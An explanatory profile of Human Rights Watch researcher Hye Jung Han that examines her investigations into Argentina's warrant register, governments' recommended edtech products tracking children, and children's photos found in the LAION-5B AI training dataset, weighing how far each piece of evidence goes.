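# Hye Jung Han's career and work on children's rights and technology at Human Rights Watch

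## Hye Jung Han's career and her role at Human Rights Watch

Hye Jung Han is a senior researcher and advocate at Human Rights Watch, an international non-governmental organisation that investigates and campaigns against human rights abuses. She works in its Children's Rights Division and specialises in children's rights and technology. She led the organisation's 2022 investigation of online learning products, and in 2024 she reported finding children's personal photos in LAION-5B, an open dataset that developers have used to train AI image generators. Most of her published work concerns children's personal data and the governments and companies that collect it.

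### Education, earlier posts and present title

Han worked in humanitarian aid before turning to children's rights and technology. Her Human Rights Watch staff page, *Hye Jung Han*, lists a bachelor's degree in international relations from Stanford University and a dual master's degree in conflict management and international economics from Johns Hopkins University. It lists no law degree, though some press reports call her a lawyer.

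Her earlier posts were all with United Nations bodies. In South Sudan, she worked on aid for children and families with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and with the UN peacekeeping mission. She also went on secondment to the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, to support cross-border negotiations. Before moving to Human Rights Watch, she advised UNICEF teams around the world on the ethical use of data and technology in delivering aid. This is a practical problem for aid agencies because their registers of families who receive help also show where vulnerable people live. The staff page gives no dates for these posts.

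Human Rights Watch does not state the year Han joined. In June 2019 it published a job advert titled *Researcher and Advocate on Children's Rights in the Digital Age*. The post resembles the one Han holds, but the advert does not show that she filled that opening. The earliest dated article traceable to her at the organisation appeared in March 2020.

Human Rights Watch listed Han as a "researcher and advocate" in a copy of its staff page stored on 5 December 2025, and as a "senior researcher and advocate" in a copy stored on 14 July 2026. Neither copy says when her title changed.

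Human Rights Watch lists three reports under Han's name: one on education during the Covid-19 pandemic (2021), one on online learning products (2022) and a follow-up on those products in Brazil (2023). It also lists shorter articles on a wider range of subjects, including software that spied on students' laptops in Singapore (February 2021), data about Ukraine's children (March 2022) and the surveillance of children in Moscow (December 2022). Nearly all of this work concerns technology, although Human Rights Watch also credits her with a December 2024 article on democracy in South Korea.

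### What a researcher and advocate does

Han's title has two parts because the person who investigates an abuse at Human Rights Watch also campaigns to stop it. The 2019 advert describes in full what this involves for children's rights online.

The researcher first chooses what to investigate. Human Rights Watch suggested the surveillance of children's digital lives, harm from automated decisions, and the conflict between protecting children online and respecting their freedom of expression. The researcher then interviews children, parents and experts, and gathers material from governments, academics, technologists and open sources. They present the findings in reports, press releases, opinion articles, testimony, and submissions to treaty bodies, the UN committees that check whether states keep to human rights treaties. After publication, the researcher presses companies to build protections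 into their products and governments to change their policies, and proposes new laws where existing ones fall short.

Applicants had to know international human rights law and be able to explain complex technical subjects to people outside the field, but they did not need training in technology design or data science. The role combined documenting abuses with helping to devise strategies for changing the laws behind them, which is standard at Human Rights Watch. The organisation's advert for a *Researcher, Koreas*, with a deadline in November 2026, lists the same duties.

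This arrangement matters when weighing Han's work, because she is not neutral in the debates she enters and usually pairs her findings with demands. As safeguards, Human Rights Watch accepts no money from governments and puts its reports through legal and expert review before publication. However, the reviewers named in the 2021 education report's acknowledgments were colleagues at Human Rights Watch, so this review was internal, unlike the outside peer review an academic study would normally face. A better safeguard for readers is that Han's investigations tend to set out their methods and use records that other people can inspect.

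### The Children's Rights Division and the Convention

In a job advert, Human Rights Watch (2018) listed child labour, armed conflict, migration and juvenile justice as concerns of its Children's Rights Division, but not technology. A year later, the organisation sought a researcher to develop its strategy on children's rights in the digital world, which suggests that it did not yet have a settled one.

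The division measures governments against the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1989 and every UN member state except the United States has ratified. The Convention gives people under 18 their own rights, including education, privacy and freedom from discrimination. Article 3 requires that the best interests of the child be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, a phrase that recurs throughout this field. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the" primary consideration, a government may also weigh factors such as public health or cost, but it has to ask what a decision will do to children and give the answer real weight. For a school app, the test is whether the ministry that chose it considered what would happen to pupils' data.

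The Convention binds states, but most of the apps and datasets that Han studies belong to companies, so the legal argument rests on the state's duty to regulate. *Years Don't Wait for Them*, Human Rights Watch's 2021 education report, argued that where children depend on private services for their schooling, states should ensure that those providers do not infringe children's other rights, including privacy. It cited a March 2021 general comment on the digital environment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the Convention. General comments are authoritative interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as the treaty does. Han often recommends national legislation because it can bind companies directly.

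### Children in Argentina's warrant database

Before the large edtech study, Han led an October 2020 investigation into Argentina's national register of people with outstanding arrest warrants, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about harm from AI systems. The country's justice ministry publishes the register online. Known by its Spanish initials, CONARC, it lists names, ages, national identity numbers and alleged offences.

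The central step in the research for Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* (2020) was to review 28 old versions of the register, from May 2017 to May 2020, that were publicly available on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The researchers counted at least 166 children added in that period. Theft was the most common allegation, made against 63 children. The register also contained many errors: some children appeared several times, some people had more than one identity number, and one entry listed a three-year-old as wanted for aggravated robbery. International standards forbid publishing information that could identify a child accused of a crime, so the register violated them even where its entries were accurate.

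In the organisation's view, the city of Buenos Aires made matters worse by loading the CONARC register into a facial recognition system. From April 2019, the system compared live video from the underground railway with pictures of the people on the register. CONARC holds no photographs, so the pictures came from the national population registry. Argentine children renew their identity cards between the ages of 5 and 8 and again at 14 or 15, so a 13-year-old's picture could be many years out of date.

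The researchers used tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which evaluates facial recognition algorithms, to estimate how often the system might mistake one child for another. The institute had tested three algorithms from NtechLab, the Russian company reported to have developed the recognition component of the Buenos Aires system. Human Rights Watch calculated from those results that the algorithms falsely identified children aged 10 to 16 six times as often as adults aged 24 to 40.

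The investigation's count of children is better supported than its evidence on error rates. The count comes from the government's own published records and contradicts the city's justice and security ministry, which had denied that the register held any data on minors. The sixfold error rate comes from laboratory tests with well-lit, posed photographs. These tests give good reason to expect more mistakes with children, but they do not measure the error rate on the platforms of Buenos Aires, and the mistaken arrests that the organisation reported involved adults.

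Human Rights Watch (2020) presented the findings in a letter to the city's mayor, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, and also wrote to Argentina's president. It asked the national government to remove everyone under 18 from the register, and the city to suspend facial recognition, assess its effect on human rights and publish performance figures that others could verify. NtechLab and its local partner, Danaide, did not answer requests for comment.

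### School closures and the turn to edtech

By then the pandemic had already turned Han's attention to a different kind of data collection. Edtech (educational technology) products are apps and websites that people use for teaching or learning. Adtech (advertising technology) companies, as Human Rights Watch uses the term, collect data about people to target advertising at them, and some also trade such data.

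Human Rights Watch uses an invented nine-year-old, Laila, to show how a school app can become a source of advertising data. As soon as she logs in for class, the app can start recording who she is, where she is, what she does and whom she talks to in the virtual classroom. It can also record what kind of device she has, which gives a clue to what her parents can afford. The app could then pass this information to an adtech company. Laila cannot easily refuse, since her class takes place in the app.

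Han warned early in the pandemic that online learning could put children's privacy at risk. On 27 March 2020, with schools shut in more than 160 countries, Human Rights Watch published *As Schools Close Over Coronavirus, Protect Kids’ Privacy in Online Learning* (2020). *Educational technology (EdTech) and children’s right to privacy* (2021), published by the children's rights charity Humanium, attributes it to Han. The Human Rights Watch article mainly compared school records with health data. Many countries have rules on how anyone may use or disclose health data, even in an emergency. School records can be just as revealing, with home addresses and notes on behaviour, yet most countries had no data privacy law that protected children. The article also warned that governments were choosing products in a hurry and would struggle to hold the providers to account afterwards.

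Three products served as examples. Two of them, the classroom app ClassDojo and DingTalk, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were on a list of distance learning options from UNESCO, the UN's education agency. Critics had objected to how much data ClassDojo collected on children. The company replied that it did not rent or sell information to third parties and deleted data from inactive accounts after a year. Critics had accused DingTalk of letting teachers monitor students remotely without consent; the company did not respond. The Italian government had recommended the third product, Google's G Suite for Education. New Mexico was suing Google for collecting children's information without their parents' consent, a claim the company had called "factually wrong".

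The article relied on second-hand evidence from existing complaints, a pending lawsuit and the companies' own descriptions of their policies, so readers could not tell who was right. Settling that would have required examining what the apps actually did. The article's more lasting point was that a school that adopts a product in an emergency may keep it for years, and the provider may keep the data. It recommended that governments check a product's privacy protections before selecting it.

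### "Years Don't Wait for Them"

Human Rights Watch published its large study of the closures in May 2021. Han wrote it with two colleagues in the division, Bede Sheppard and Elin Martínez, and dozens of other staff did research for it. The study is mainly about access to education, with a small part on privacy.

The evidence came from more than 470 interviews, held in over 30 languages between April 2020 and April 2021, with people in 60 countries. According to Human Rights Watch, the interviewers spoke to 154 children aged 8 to 17, 12 older school students, more than 137 parents or other carers, and at least 177 teachers and other education professionals. Nobody was paid to take part, though some people had their phone and data costs covered. Most children appear under invented names.

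Almost all of the interviews took place by phone, message or video call. This was a problem for a study of exclusion, because the children hit hardest by closures often had no electricity or internet connection. The writers acknowledged this and declined to draw general conclusions about any single country. Their interviews are good evidence of how children lost access to schooling, but not of how common each problem was.

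The interviews describe old inequalities that did much more harm once lessons depended on a device. A mother in Lagos who had lost her cleaning job could not buy the smartphone that a teacher asked for. On Borneo, a 17-year-old rode 24 kilometres by motorbike four times a week to find a signal strong enough to receive her assignments. A boy in Armenia with a hearing disability had to follow sign language on a phone screen split into seven. Meanwhile, a teacher at a private school in São Paulo who had taught through a digital platform for five years carried on much as before. Some children dropped out altogether. A 14-year-old in Nepal started work when his family ran out of food and no longer expected to go back to school. But some children felt that they had learned more at home than they would have at school.

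The report mostly recommended reopening schools, protecting education budgets and finding the children who had not returned. It also recommended that governments provide affordable internet access and suitable devices for every student. That alone would put more children in front of commercial products that nobody had checked, but the report attached conditions. Education ministries that used online learning should examine whether the tools protected children's privacy, include data protection clauses in their contracts with edtech providers, and train teachers to protect children's data.

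Interviews were a poor way to find out whether governments were doing any of this, because pupils and teachers can't see where an app sends children's data. Han's next report examined the products themselves and concluded that few governments had checked whether the edtech they endorsed or bought was safe for children (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

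## The technical investigation of online learning products

Human Rights Watch published Han's report, *“How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?”*, on 25 May 2022. The title comes from an interview with a nine-year-old in Istanbul. The report covers 163 edtech products that 49 governments recommended during the pandemic. Software tests showed that most of them sent pupils' data to other companies or could do so. According to the acknowledgments in Human Rights Watch (2022), Han ran the static analysis of every app, tested the websites with her colleague Gabi Ivens and analysed the results.

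Two outside specialists worked on the investigation. Esther Onfroy, founder of the Defensive Lab Agency, ran the dynamic analysis. Surya Mattu, a data engineer and journalist at the news outlet The Markup, adapted his website scanner for the project. Both also served as the report's outside technical reviewers, so they were reviewing work they had contributed to.

### Choosing the products

The researchers began with the emergency education plans of 68 of the world's most populous countries. Forty-nine of the plans included online learning, and the researchers drew their sample from the products that education ministries in those countries had endorsed or bought. Some ministries had recommended hundreds, so the researchers used a random number generator to pick at most ten from each of those lists. Seven countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, leave many such decisions to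 states or regions, so the researchers took the two most populous states or regions in each.

The sample contained 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 products that came as both. They range from ministries' own lesson sites to Zoom, YouTube and Dropbox, which were not designed for schools. The sample therefore shows what governments told children to use, not the edtech market as a whole. Where a ministry had a very long list, ten products from it can only illustrate its choices.

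### Reading code and recording traffic

Static analysis means reading an app's code to see what it can do. Han decompiled 73 Android apps, turning each finished program back into readable code, and looked for instructions that could collect a child's location, contacts or other data. She also looked for software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that developers build into their apps. An SDK gets the same access to the phone as the app that contains it. Facebook or Google can receive data through an SDK in a school app even if the child never opens a Facebook or Google product. Han checked her results against Pithus and εxodus, two automated scanners that Onfroy had created.

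Dynamic analysis means running an app and recording what data it sends, and to whom. Onfroy did this for eight apps as a final check. Four children, in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, also took part, with their guardians' consent. Each installed an app that their government had recommended and a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a phone's internet traffic through another server. They used the app several times in one day as if for school, then deleted both programs after 24 hours. Onfroy could see where the data had gone, but its content was encrypted. The team compared the results with those from simulated use of each app from the same country.

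For the websites, Han and Ivens used Blacklight, the scanner that Mattu had built for The Markup. Blacklight visits a page as a person's browser would, runs seven tests for known kinds of tracking and records which companies receive data. It can detect session recording, which captures a visitor's clicks and mouse movements, and key logging, which captures what someone types into a form before they submit it. For each site, the researchers set a VPN to the country whose government had recommended it. Early trials had shown that a site could load different trackers depending on where its visitor appeared to be, often apparently because of local data protection law. Blacklight failed on four sites in Cameroon, China and Zambia, so the researchers tested those by hand.

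Governments could have run the same tests, since the tools were free. As of November 2021, Human Rights Watch had found no government that had done a technical privacy check of the products it recommended after the pandemic began. New South Wales had assessed two of its three products, but it relied on questionnaires that the companies filled in.

### One pupil's data, from login to advertiser

Turkey's education ministry built Eğitim Bilişim Ağı (EBA), an app and website that taught children from preschool to secondary school during the closures. The app collected the phone's Android Advertising ID, a string of characters whose only purpose is to let advertisers recognise a device across apps. EBA didn't need the ID for its lessons, but in dynamic analysis it sent the ID to two internet addresses owned by Google, one of which belongs to Google Ads.

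In a submission about Turkey to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch (2023) explained that Google Ads uses such information to work out a person's interests, then auctions the chance to show that person an advert. Such auctions typically take less than a tenth of a second. A company that receives the same ID from several apps can combine the records into one profile without learning the child's name.

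The researchers saw the phone send the ID, but they did not see Google build a profile of a Turkish pupil or an advertiser bid to show one an advert. Google's policies prohibit behavioural advertising (adverts chosen from a person's past activity) to children under 13, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that Google actively checked whether the data it received came from children. Parents had little chance of finding out that the ID was being sent, because EBA had no privacy policy. The privacy policy link in Google's app store led to EBA's home page. The ministry did not answer requests for comment.

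Muse, an app for young children that Pakistan's education ministry recommended, sent Facebook the phone's advertising ID together with a longer-lasting identifier, so Facebook could still recognise the phone if a pupil reset the advertising ID. The app first contacted Facebook when it was installed, before the child had opened it.

### Results

Human Rights Watch concluded that 145 of the 163 products (89%) put children's rights at risk, contributed to undermining them or infringed them. These products sent children's data to 196 third-party companies, mostly in adtech, or gave them access to it. (Later chapters of the report put the number at 199.) Of the 42 governments that built their own edtech products, 39 made at least one with these problems. Morocco was the only government in the study that had not endorsed any such product.

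Of the 73 apps, 41 could collect the advertising ID, 21 could collect a precise location and 18 could read the contacts list. Of the 124 websites, 112 sent data to other companies through ad trackers, with an average of six each. Z-kai, a site that Japan's education ministry endorsed for all school ages, had 54. The researchers also found session recording on 23 sites and key logging on 16.

In 2020, The Markup found third-party trackers on about 85% of the 80,000 most popular websites. The rate for the school sites was similar, at 90%, even though governments had told children to visit them. Twelve of the school sites, including public ones in France, Argentina and Bavaria, had no third-party trackers, which shows that tracking was not technically necessary.

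The first press release, Human Rights Watch's *Governments Harm Children’s Rights in Online Learning*, gave slightly different figures of 146 out of 164 products. According to a corrections note of 11 July 2022, the figures changed because Human Rights Watch removed one product after the company behind it objected that its government had not clearly recommended the product for children. The percentage stayed the same. The organisation also corrected technical details for several other products, including Microsoft Teams, Cisco Webex and Minecraft: Education Edition.

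That month Human Rights Watch released its technical evidence, with a short privacy profile of each product. Readers can open the Blacklight results for each site through the organization's *Explore the data*. Checking the apps takes more work because, as the organization's *Read Me* explains, anyone repeating the static analysis must look up which version Han examined and decompile it again.

### How far the evidence goes

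The 89% figure combines products that the researchers saw sending data with products whose code merely allowed it. Static analysis cannot tell these apart, because an app may never run everything in its code. But Blacklight records actual traffic, and it showed that 112 of the 145 products counted had a website that sent data to other companies. At most 33 products therefore depend on the app tests alone, and for a few of those, such as India's e-Pathshala, dynamic analysis showed the app transmitting data.

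The figures for children affected deserve more caution. Human Rights Watch estimated that eight apps could collect a permanent hardware identifier from 15.6 billion users, about twice the world's population. The number makes sense only as a count of installations, and YouTube alone accounts for 10 billion of them. The estimates for apps aimed at children are more useful. For example, 33 such apps could collect the advertising ID from about 86.9 million children, although teachers and parents install these apps too.

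The tests also could not show why a company collected data or what the recipient did with it. The same code may help a developer fix crashes and help an advertiser choose an audience. Han's team tried to narrow down the possibilities by looking at who owned each tracker and how the owner marketed it, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. The tests ran between March and August 2021, with further checks that November, so the results may not describe the products at other times.

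### What companies and governments replied

Human Rights Watch sent its findings to 95 edtech companies, 199 adtech companies and all 49 governments. By 24 May 2022, it had heard from 48 of the edtech companies, 78 of the adtech companies and 10 governments.

On sites that admit only verified pupils, the researchers examined only the pages before login because they would not pose as a real child. Several edtech companies objected that these pages were for adults and that the classrooms behind the login were private. South Korea's educational broadcaster, EBS, pointed to a separate class website, which EBS said shared no user data with third parties. The researchers had not tested that site because it required a student login.

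Human Rights Watch answered that it had tested pages that governments recommended for children, or that children probably had to pass through to reach their lessons. This response addresses well whether ministries had vetted what they recommended, but not how much tracking pupils encountered during lessons.

The parent organisation of ST Math, a maths programme that Texas provided to schools, raised the same objection, and the Texas Education Agency agreed. But Han had found the trackers and key logging on free games that need no account and are meant for children as young as preschool age. According to the Star-Telegram's *Remote learning platform used by Texas schools changes data collection after report*, the organisation still called the findings misleading but decided to remove trackers that sent data to Facebook, LinkedIn and Google's advertising arm.

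Other companies said the code was present but inactive. Cisco denied that Webex collected advertising IDs or precise locations, and said it had switched off data collection in two Google SDKs. Zoom said it did not use Google's analytics SDK. Human Rights Watch replied that the SDK was still in the version of Zoom it had tested, which shows only that the code was there. The dispute remains unsettled for apps that Onfroy did not run.

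The traffic records are stronger evidence in the case of CBC Kids, a Canadian public broadcaster's site that Quebec had recommended. The broadcaster acknowledged 13 trackers and said that four were inactive and eight served performance, functionality or safety. Human Rights Watch had recorded 29 trackers sending data, including the four that the broadcaster called inactive, but could not confirm what the eight were for.

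Adtech companies mostly denied knowing that they received children's data and said their clients were responsible for not sending it. The edtech companies often denied collecting it at all, so a parent would have had no obvious place to complain.

### The Brazilian retest

Han's team followed up on nine products from the original study that were endorsed by the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Minas Gerais. In *Brazil: Online Learning Tools Harvest Children's Data*, Human Rights Watch (2023) reported new Blacklight tests from November 2022, which it reviewed in January 2023. One product, DragonLearn, had gone offline since the original study. The other eight were all still sending data to third parties.

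| Website | Companies receiving data: first report | Companies: retest | Ad trackers: first report | Ad trackers: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centro de Mídias (São Paulo state) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Descomplica | 20 | 26 | 30 | 37 |
| Escola Mais | 6 | 37 | 11 | 34 |
| Estude em Casa (Minas Gerais state) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Explicaê | 5 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| MangaHigh | 4 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Revisa Enem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
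| Stoodi | 18 | 16 | 24 | 20 |

Publicity alone had not fixed the problem. Three sites were sending data to more companies than before, and Escola Mais had added session recording and key logging. MangaHigh had cut its trackers and dropped session recording, but it still logged keystrokes. Human Rights Watch described Revisa Enem as free of advertising-specific trackers, which seems inconsistent with the two ad trackers listed in the organization's entry for the product.

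Minas Gerais had insisted in April 2022 that Estude em Casa collected no data for advertising. The state's education secretariat removed all ad tracking from the site on 24 March 2023, after Human Rights Watch sent it the new results. São Paulo's secretariat did not reply to four requests for comment and continued to endorse seven of the sites, including its own. Stoodi acknowledged the findings but said that its users were at least 16 and that it did not sell their data.

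Escola Mais also ignored four requests, then got in touch after the press covered the story. It said it had meant to track parents. The company kept the trackers on its main website. As Human Rights Watch's *Brazilian Company Moves to Shield Students from Data Surveillance* (2023) describes, the company removed the links that led pupils through that site to their lessons and promised them a direct route instead.

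### Changes elsewhere

Some ministries outside Brazil also acted. According to Human Rights Watch's *Some Governments, Companies Take Steps to Protect Children* (2023), France removed ad tracking from two language-learning sites. Indonesia removed it from its website but not from its app. New South Wales, Victoria, Ecuador and Catalonia said they had opened investigations. Muse's developer withdrew it from the market, and eboard, schoolFox and Storyline Online rebuilt their products to stop the tracking. Human Rights Watch's *#StudentsNotProducts Accomplishments* records that India's government announced an outside security audit of its Diksha app after the app had exposed the personal data of nearly 600,000 children.

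These cases cover a small part of the original sample. In February 2023 Human Rights Watch said that many of the governments and companies it had investigated were still tracking children, and that they cited the lack of laws requiring them to stop.

More recent evidence on Android apps in general suggests that sharing the advertising ID remains common. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) examined apps whose consent banners follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, an advertising industry standard. Network traffic showed that 66.2% of them shared the advertising ID without a lawful basis. In a further round of tests, 55.3% shared it before the user had touched the banner. These were not school apps, so finding out whether EBA or the other products from 2021 still send the ID would require testing their current versions.

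## The search for children's photos in an AI training dataset

Han began working on AI image generators after reports that pupils in Brazilian schools were using AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of a person) of their classmates. She told the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, in *Photos of Brazilian Children Are Used without Consent to Feed AI* (2024), that she decided to investigate after learning of more than 80 young victims in several states. Human Rights Watch reported at least 85 victims, all girls, in six states. Their classmates had taken photos from the girls' social media profiles, turned them into sexually explicit images and circulated the results.

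Han looked into the data behind the tools because she wanted to know how they could make such realistic pictures of Brazilian children, Roytburg (2024) reported for Fortune magazine in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials*. Lavoipierre (2024), in *The world's biggest AI models were trained using images of Australian kids*, traced the Australian part of the research to an incident at a school near Melbourne, where a pupil had allegedly used AI to make fake nude images of female students.

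### How a family photo gets into LAION-5B

Developers train an image generator on pictures paired with text so that it can produce a picture from a written description. LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion such pairs that LAION, a German non-profit, assembled in 2022 for research. Each entry gives an image's web address and caption. The dataset contains no image files, as LAION (2023) stressed, so anyone who wants to train a model on the pictures has to download them from those addresses.

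Suppose a parent posted a captioned birthday photo on a personal blog. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs a program that follows links across the web and saves copies of the pages it reaches. This automated bulk copying is called scraping. LAION's software went through Common Crawl's archive, collected image addresses and their captions, and filtered out some of the material. An AI company that uses the resulting list downloads the birthday photo along with billions of other pictures. Nobody asks the parent for permission at any stage. If the parent later deletes the photo, the link stops working, but the company still has its copy.

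Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, reported that the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two popular image generators, had trained them partly on LAION-5B. LAION had advised against using the dataset for finished products. It also could not have checked the images by eye, because one person viewing an image a second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would need almost 800 years to see them all.

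### The Stanford finding

In December 2023, before Han examined LAION-5B, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on online abuse, reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) gave his count as 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and complained that it had learned of the study from a journalist a day before publication. 404 Media, a technology news outlet, found that LAION's lead engineer had earlier told a researcher there was "no guarantee" that the filters had caught everything.

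Two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, then gave LAION lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known abuse images or their web addresses. LAION compared these with codes for its own entries and found 2,236 matches without anyone having to open the images. It called this an upper limit on the number of links to material the organisations knew about, and thought many of the links no longer worked.

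Han searched for ordinary photos of children, and Lavoipierre reported that she found no new abuse images. But Han argued that the two kinds of material were dangerous together, because a model trained on both sexualised images and photos of real Australian children could combine what it had learned from each.

### The photos Han found

On 10 June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that Han had found 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states, including newborn babies, children blowing out birthday candles and teenagers at a school carnival. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported another 190 photos of children from every Australian state and territory. Han also called on the US Congress to act in a Just Security article, *Children’s Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, and reported finding 41 children's photos among 600 images.

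The dataset consists only of links and captions, but some entries still identified the children in the photos. One Australian photo showed two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. Its caption gave their full names and ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could find no information about the boys elsewhere on the internet. In other cases, the web address contained a child's name, or data stored in the image file showed where the photo was taken.

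The Australian photos included First Nations children, and some captions named the specific First Nations people a child belonged to. In SBS News' *Personal photos of Australian children secretly used to train AI*, Han said that nobody had previously reported images of First Nations people in such datasets. Many First Nations communities restrict the reproduction of photos of people who have died during the mourning period. Families cannot enforce that restriction once developers have used a photo for training.

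Another entry was a close-up of two boys pulling faces, taken from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had set the video to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results. Human Rights Watch said the scraping appeared to break YouTube's terms of service, which mostly forbid collecting information that could identify a person. YouTube did not respond to the organization's request for comment.

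Han also said that some photos came from parts of school websites that were not really open to the public. LAION rejected this, telling Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that everything Human Rights Watch had found was publicly available. The two sides were partly using "public" in different senses. An unlisted video has no password, so anyone with the link can watch it, and a crawler can reach it if the link appears on another page. LAION was probably right that its links led to pages anyone could open. Human Rights Watch argued that the families had shown the photos to a few people and could reasonably expect that strangers would not find them.

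Photos that are accessible online are not necessarily legal to use. In CHOICE's *Photos of Australian kids found in huge AI training data set*, the law academic Katharine Kemp pointed to a 2021 decision by Australia's privacy regulator against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped pictures of people from websites. The regulator ruled that the pictures were still personal information even though they were already online.

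### Why the counts cannot be scaled up

Human Rights Watch said it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 of its 5.85 billion entries. Information Age reported that the Australian sample contained 5,850 links, so the 190 photos are about 3% of it. The 41 photos in the US article are about 7% of the 600 images that Han reviewed.

These percentages would apply to the whole dataset only if Han had drawn the entries at random, and the accounts of how she chose them conflict. Xataka On's *AI Models Are Being Trained With Photos of Children* reported that Han described the Australian set as random. Lavoipierre wrote that it covered subjects from potatoes to planets. LAION called the samples "handpicked". Human Rights Watch's press releases on Brazil and Australia do not explain how she selected the entries or identify which copy of the dataset she used, although LAION had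 withdrawn the dataset months earlier. Han disclosed much more about her methods in her edtech study, which described the sampling procedure and included published test results.

Han's sample was probably not random. If a random sample of one entry in a million had contained 190 identifiable photos of Australian children, the full dataset would hold about 190 million of them, or roughly seven for every person in Australia. That is hard to believe of a collection drawn from the whole web. Much more likely, the selection favoured pictures of children, or of Australia. For the same reason, Han's remark to Lavoipierre that children seemed over-represented in the dataset may be truer of her sample than of LAION-5B as a whole.

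LAION went too far in the other direction when it said that nobody could draw conclusions from so small a sample. A single captioned photo is enough to show that the filters let identifiable children through. Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001% of the entries, so its statement that it had probably found only a small part of the total is also reasonable, but nobody can tell from the data how large the total is.

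### Whether models can reproduce the photos

LAION confirmed that the photos were in its dataset. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a submission on Brazil to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, dated the confirmation to 1 June 2024, nine days before the Brazilian findings came out. Human Rights Watch also said that AI models, including those trained on LAION-5B, "can reproduce identical copies of the material they were trained on", but LAION denied that these models could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel.

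In support, Human Rights Watch cited *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator of this type. They took the captions of the 350,000 most heavily duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They recovered near-exact copies of about a hundred training images, or about one in 3,500. This shows that copying can happen, but the researchers had deliberately looked where it was most likely. A family photo from a little-read blog that appears only once in the data is much less likely to be copied.

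The experiment is also several years old and used an early model, so it doesn't show how often current generators copy images. Simon Lucey, who directs the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, told SBS News that research had shown individual images leaking "in some instances". Lavoipierre knew of no case in which a generator had accidentally reproduced a real child's picture. Human Rights Watch had reason to warn of the risk, but its wording made copying sound more common than the evidence suggests.

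### Whether the photos contributed to deepfakes

Han told Roytburg that the photos had "absolutely contributed" to the model's ability to make realistic images of Brazilian children, including sexually explicit ones. This is probably true in a weak sense, since every picture in a training set can have some small influence on the model. But the 170 Brazilian photos make up about one in every 34 million entries in the dataset. Han did not compare models trained with and without them, and it would be surprising if anyone could see the difference.

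The evidence connecting LAION-trained models in general to abuse is stronger. Roytburg described a 404 Media investigation into a website where users had requested and received sexualised images of young-looking people from such models. This shows that the models could produce such images, but does not trace any of them to the photos Han found.

There is also no evidence connecting those photos to the deepfakes that prompted her research. The pupils in Brazil started from pictures on their classmates' social media profiles, and a tool can alter a picture supplied by its user without having been trained on photos of the victim. In the Melbourne case, Information Age noted that it was unclear which systems the alleged offender had used, so they may not have been trained on LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* nevertheless stated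 as fact that developers had used the children's images to train models that others then used to make sexual deepfakes of children. The organization's published evidence supports only the claim that the photos were in a dataset used to train some popular generators, and that people have used generators of that kind to abuse children.

The abuse has continued. SaferNet (2026), a Brazilian online safety organisation, classified 264 web addresses and found material involving crimes against children, including artificial abuse imagery, at 139 of them. Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), the accounts used pictures from official school websites and social media pages, and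 much of the content was AI-generated. Here too, someone could take a victim's photo directly from the school's page without using a training dataset.

### Whether families should take the photos down

LAION responded to the privacy problem by saying that families should remove children's pictures from the public internet. It pointed out that deleting a link from LAION-5B leaves the original picture online, where other organisations can collect it for datasets they never publish. It told Information Age that "parents should behave responsibly" and not post sensitive information about their children.

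Han replied that this put the burden on the wrong people. She told SBS News that families have every right to share happy moments online, and that it is unfair to make them defend themselves against a technology that is "fundamentally impossible to protect against". In her view, governments should protect the pictures by passing laws on children's data.

LAION's point was technically sound, because taking down the original is the only single step that keeps a photo from every future scraper. It would also stop someone from copying the picture directly from a school's page. But this advice comes too late for photos that developers have already downloaded, and it assumes that parents control the picture. Nurseries, schools and sports clubs also post photos of children, as Kemp observed, and parents who agree to this may not realize how else the photos could be used. The bioethicist Evie Kendal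 told Dudley-Nicholson, in *Photos of Aussie kids scraped, used by popular AI tool*, that permission to use a photo on a school website does not cover putting it in an AI dataset.

Han had also asked LAION to keep children's data out of future datasets and to check regularly for any that had been included anyway. She told Roytburg that, at the time of the Brazilian findings, LAION had agreed to neither request. Common Crawl's director had already said that filtering the material was LAION's job. As in the edtech investigation, each organisation involved could say that another should have acted.

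### The removal

LAION promised in June 2024 to remove the links Han had reported, but by 16 August it had not told Human Rights Watch that the work was done. On 30 August it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset with about 5.5 billion entries. In September, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos it had reported, which it said showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, were gone from the new dataset.

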